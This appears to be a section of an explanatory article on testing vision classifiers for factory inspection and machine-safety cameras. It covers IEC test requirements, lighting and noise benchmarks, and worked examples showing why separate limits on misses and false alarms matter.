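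Dust causes the same confusion. *Smart-Inspect* (2020), a system that finds defects as small as 5 micrometres in smartphone glass, sometimes classified specks of dust as scratches or pits. The paper recommends a dust-free enclosure, which is probably better than training the classifier to ignore specks.

Researchers still use impulse noise on inspection models. *A Feature Memory Rearrangement Network for Visual Inspection of Textured Surface Defects* (2022) replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values and called the result speckle noise. Its stated reason, that inspection models must be robust under uncertainty, would justify almost any corruption.

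### How protective cameras are tested today

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already has rules for cameras that protect people from machines, and they rely on physical tests. Part 4-2 of its *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 61496-4-2, 2022) covers a single camera pointed at a regular pattern, such as a black-and-white chequerboard. The device switches the machine off when anything large enough hides part of the pattern, without recognising whether it is a person.

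The tester places opaque objects in the monitored zone. Cylinders represent fingers and hands, cones represent arms and legs, and a sphere 200 millimetres across represents the thickness of a body. Their surfaces must include black, white and reflective material like that on safety clothing. The device must detect them at rest and at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second. In an endurance test, the object with the least contrast stays in place for 96 hours.

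Real lamps then shine on the pattern or at the camera. The specification has two levels of severity:

| Light | Must keep working normally | Must not fail dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light on the pattern | 100 lux | 50 lux |
| Bright light on the pattern | 1,500 lux | 3,000 lux |
| Filament lamp shining at the camera | 1,500 lux | 3,000 lux |
| Fluorescent lamp shining at the camera | 750 lux | 1,500 lux |

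At the harsher level, the device may stop the machine unnecessarily, but it must not miss the test object. The tester also points a laser into the lens.

The manufacturer must also consider a list of sensor faults and may not exclude any of them as too unlikely. The list includes a static image, or frozen frame, and a pixel stuck at a high or low value. The stuck pixel is the closest fault in these rules to salt-and-pepper noise, but the rules treat it as a single permanent fault, not as random specks over 5 per cent of the image.

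If a fault is harmless by itself but dangerous in poor conditions, such as low contrast, the manufacturer has to treat the combination as one fault. IEC accepts analysis, simulation or a test with the fault present as evidence for such combinations, so a tester could use software to add stuck pixels to low-contrast images.

Dirt on the camera window must lead to a safe state. If the device can no longer detect the test object, it must switch the machine off within its normal response time, or within 5 seconds if detection has only deteriorated. The specification leaves the exact test procedures for dirt to be developed, so photographs taken through dirty covers could be useful.

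### When the camera has to recognise people

IEC TS 61496-4-2 does not cover complex classification, and neither does part 4-3 of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), which is for stereo cameras, so a neural network that tells people from forklifts needs other rules. Both documents refer to IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) for whatever they leave out. That specification covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects, and sets limits for dangerous losses of detection caused by the surroundings. A buyer should start from those limits when setting a pass mark for a protective camera.

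A full International Standard is due to replace the 2019 specification. A Slovenian catalogue lists the draft as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026). The draft adds rules for simulation models, among other changes. Voting on it closed on 1 May 2026, but the text may still change.

For machine learning, IEC TS 62998-3 (IEC, 2023) requires manufacturers to use training data of sufficient quality and to verify how the data affect detection. They must also analyse whether their test methods, such as synthetic test patterns, represent the intended use. A manufacturer that tests a protective camera with impulse noise therefore has to explain why that camera would produce such noise.

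### What software tests can add

A software test cannot replace the lamps and test objects, because it begins with a finished image. A real lamp shining at the camera causes reflections inside the lens, saturates the sensor and makes the camera change its exposure. Brightening a stored photograph reproduces only some of these effects.

Response time also matters, because a person keeps walking while the classifier is failing to see them. For devices that detect objects larger than 55 and up to 200 millimetres across, IEC recommends a minimum distance between the monitored zone and the danger:

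$$S=1600\,T+850$$

*S* is in millimetres, and *T* is the time in seconds that the whole system needs to stop the machine. If *T* is half a second, the distance is 1,650 millimetres, plus an allowance for the size of the test object. If noise makes the classifier miss three more frames in a row at 30 frames a second, *T* grows by a tenth of a second and the person gets 160 millimetres closer. The criterion should therefore limit consecutive missed frames, as it should for a sign reader.

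Software tests cover more variety than physical tests with a black cylinder. A network trained to recognise people may rightly ignore the cylinder, and even a network that detects it may miss a crouching worker in grey overalls. Testing on thousands of photographs of people in different clothes and postures, with realistic corruptions, can reveal such failures, so a protective classifier needs software tests as well as physical ones.

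Corruption tests could also adopt IEC's two levels of severity. Up to the first level, the classifier must recognise people and let the machine run when nobody is there. Between the first and second levels, it may stop the machine unnecessarily but must not miss anyone. Suppose that, in 1,000 hazy images of people, one system recognises 900, reports a blocked view in 95 and misses 5 without warning. Another recognises 950 and misses 50 without warning. The second system has higher accuracy but ten times as many dangerous failures.

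### Benchmarks for inspection

Many inspection models learn only from pictures of good parts. They give each new part a score for how unusual it looks, and the station rejects the part if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. AU-PRO measures how well the model locates the defects.

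MVTec AD 2, a 2025 dataset, tests such models under real lighting changes. Its eight inspection scenarios, including shiny sheet metal and transparent vials, were each photographed under at least four lighting conditions. According to *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition on this dataset, the AU-PRO of the model MSFlow was 51.1 per cent lower under mixed lighting than on the standard test set.

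*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) used two versions of another model to compare each lighting condition with regular lighting. The table gives the change in percentage points for each version.

| Lighting | AUROC | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 and +1.1 | −0.3 and +0.5 |
| Underexposed | −2.6 and −4.0 | −3.1 and −4.7 |
| First additional condition | −5.1 and −1.7 | −4.3 and −9.3 |
| Fourth additional condition (vials only) | +6.7 and +12.0 | −8.9 and −13.2 |

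Too little light reduced performance more than too much. For the vials, the models became better at identifying which images showed a defect but worse at locating the defect, so a buyer has to decide which ability the station needs. The additional conditions are hard to interpret because the same name can refer to different lighting in different scenarios.

These scores can also miss a serious failure. If dim light lowered every part's score by the same amount, defective parts would still score higher than good ones as often as before, and the AUROC within that condition would not change. But the station's threshold is fixed, so more defective parts would fall below it and pass inspection. An acceptance test therefore has to use the product's own threshold and count the defective parts that pass.

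Other benchmarks alter the images by computer. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in the older MVTec AD dataset with random textures. Performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and the models' ranking sometimes changed. This problem might affect a station above a dirty conveyor belt, but perhaps not one with a fixed, clean background.

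*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) adapted a model using a fifth of a set of corrupted MVTec AD images and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was about 96 to 97 per cent under defocus blur and changed brightness, but 88 per cent under Gaussian noise and 84 per cent under changed contrast. These figures do not apply to a product that stays as delivered, and a station that adapts itself to dirt or dim light is no longer the product that the tester approved.

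*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests models that check whether parts are complete and correctly placed. It simulates changes in the camera or lighting, so it makes no claim about real ones. It cites a warning from RobustAD, a benchmark of real changes, that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones. It also notes that detectors with almost perfect scores on MVTec AD do worse on real production data.

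### A million parts a year

Suppose an inspection station checks one million parts a year and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are defective. With a clean lens it misses 1 per cent of the defective parts, so 10 escape each year. For a tenth of the year the lens is dirty and the miss rate rises to 5 per cent. The number of extra escaped defects is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.001\times0.1\times(0.05-0.01)=4$$

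The yearly total of missed defects rises from 10 to 14. Whether this increase is tolerable depends on the part. Four more defective tin lids hardly matter, but each additional defective brake disc could cause an accident.

Now suppose the false-alarm rate, the share of good parts that the station rejects, also rises from 1 to 5 per cent while the lens is dirty. There are 999,000 good parts a year, so the number of extra rejected parts is

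$$999{,}000\times0.1\times(0.05-0.01)=3{,}996$$

The same increase in the error rate causes 4 extra escapes and almost 4,000 extra false alarms, because good parts are 999 times as common as defective ones.

False alarms can lead to more escapes if people recheck the rejected parts. While the lens is dirty, the station rejects 95 defective parts and 4,995 good ones, or about 53 good parts for every defective one. An inspector who has just cleared 50 parts in a row may well clear the next one too, even if it is defective.

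A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The table compares three stations over a year. "Balanced accuracy" is accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of good and defective parts.

| Station | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy in production | Escaped defects | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 97% | 95.0% | 10 | 49,950 |
| B | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99.0% | 50 | 9,990 |
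| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 |

A and B score equally well on the balanced test, although B lets through five times as many defects. In production, the station that accepts everything has the highest accuracy.

A limit on the performance drop would not help either. If dirt made the original station miss every defective part while its false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, its accuracy in production would fall from 99.0 to 98.9 per cent.

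The criterion therefore needs separate limits for misses and false alarms under each realistic corruption. The limit on misses is harder to test because it requires many different defective parts. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires testing 299 defective parts without a miss, nearly a third of those this factory makes in a year.

The factory can also shorten the time the lens stays dirty. If the station checked a reference part at the start of every shift and signaled for cleaning when the image had changed, the lens might be dirty for a hundredth of the year instead of a tenth. The extra escapes would then fall from 4 a year to 0.4 with the same classifier.
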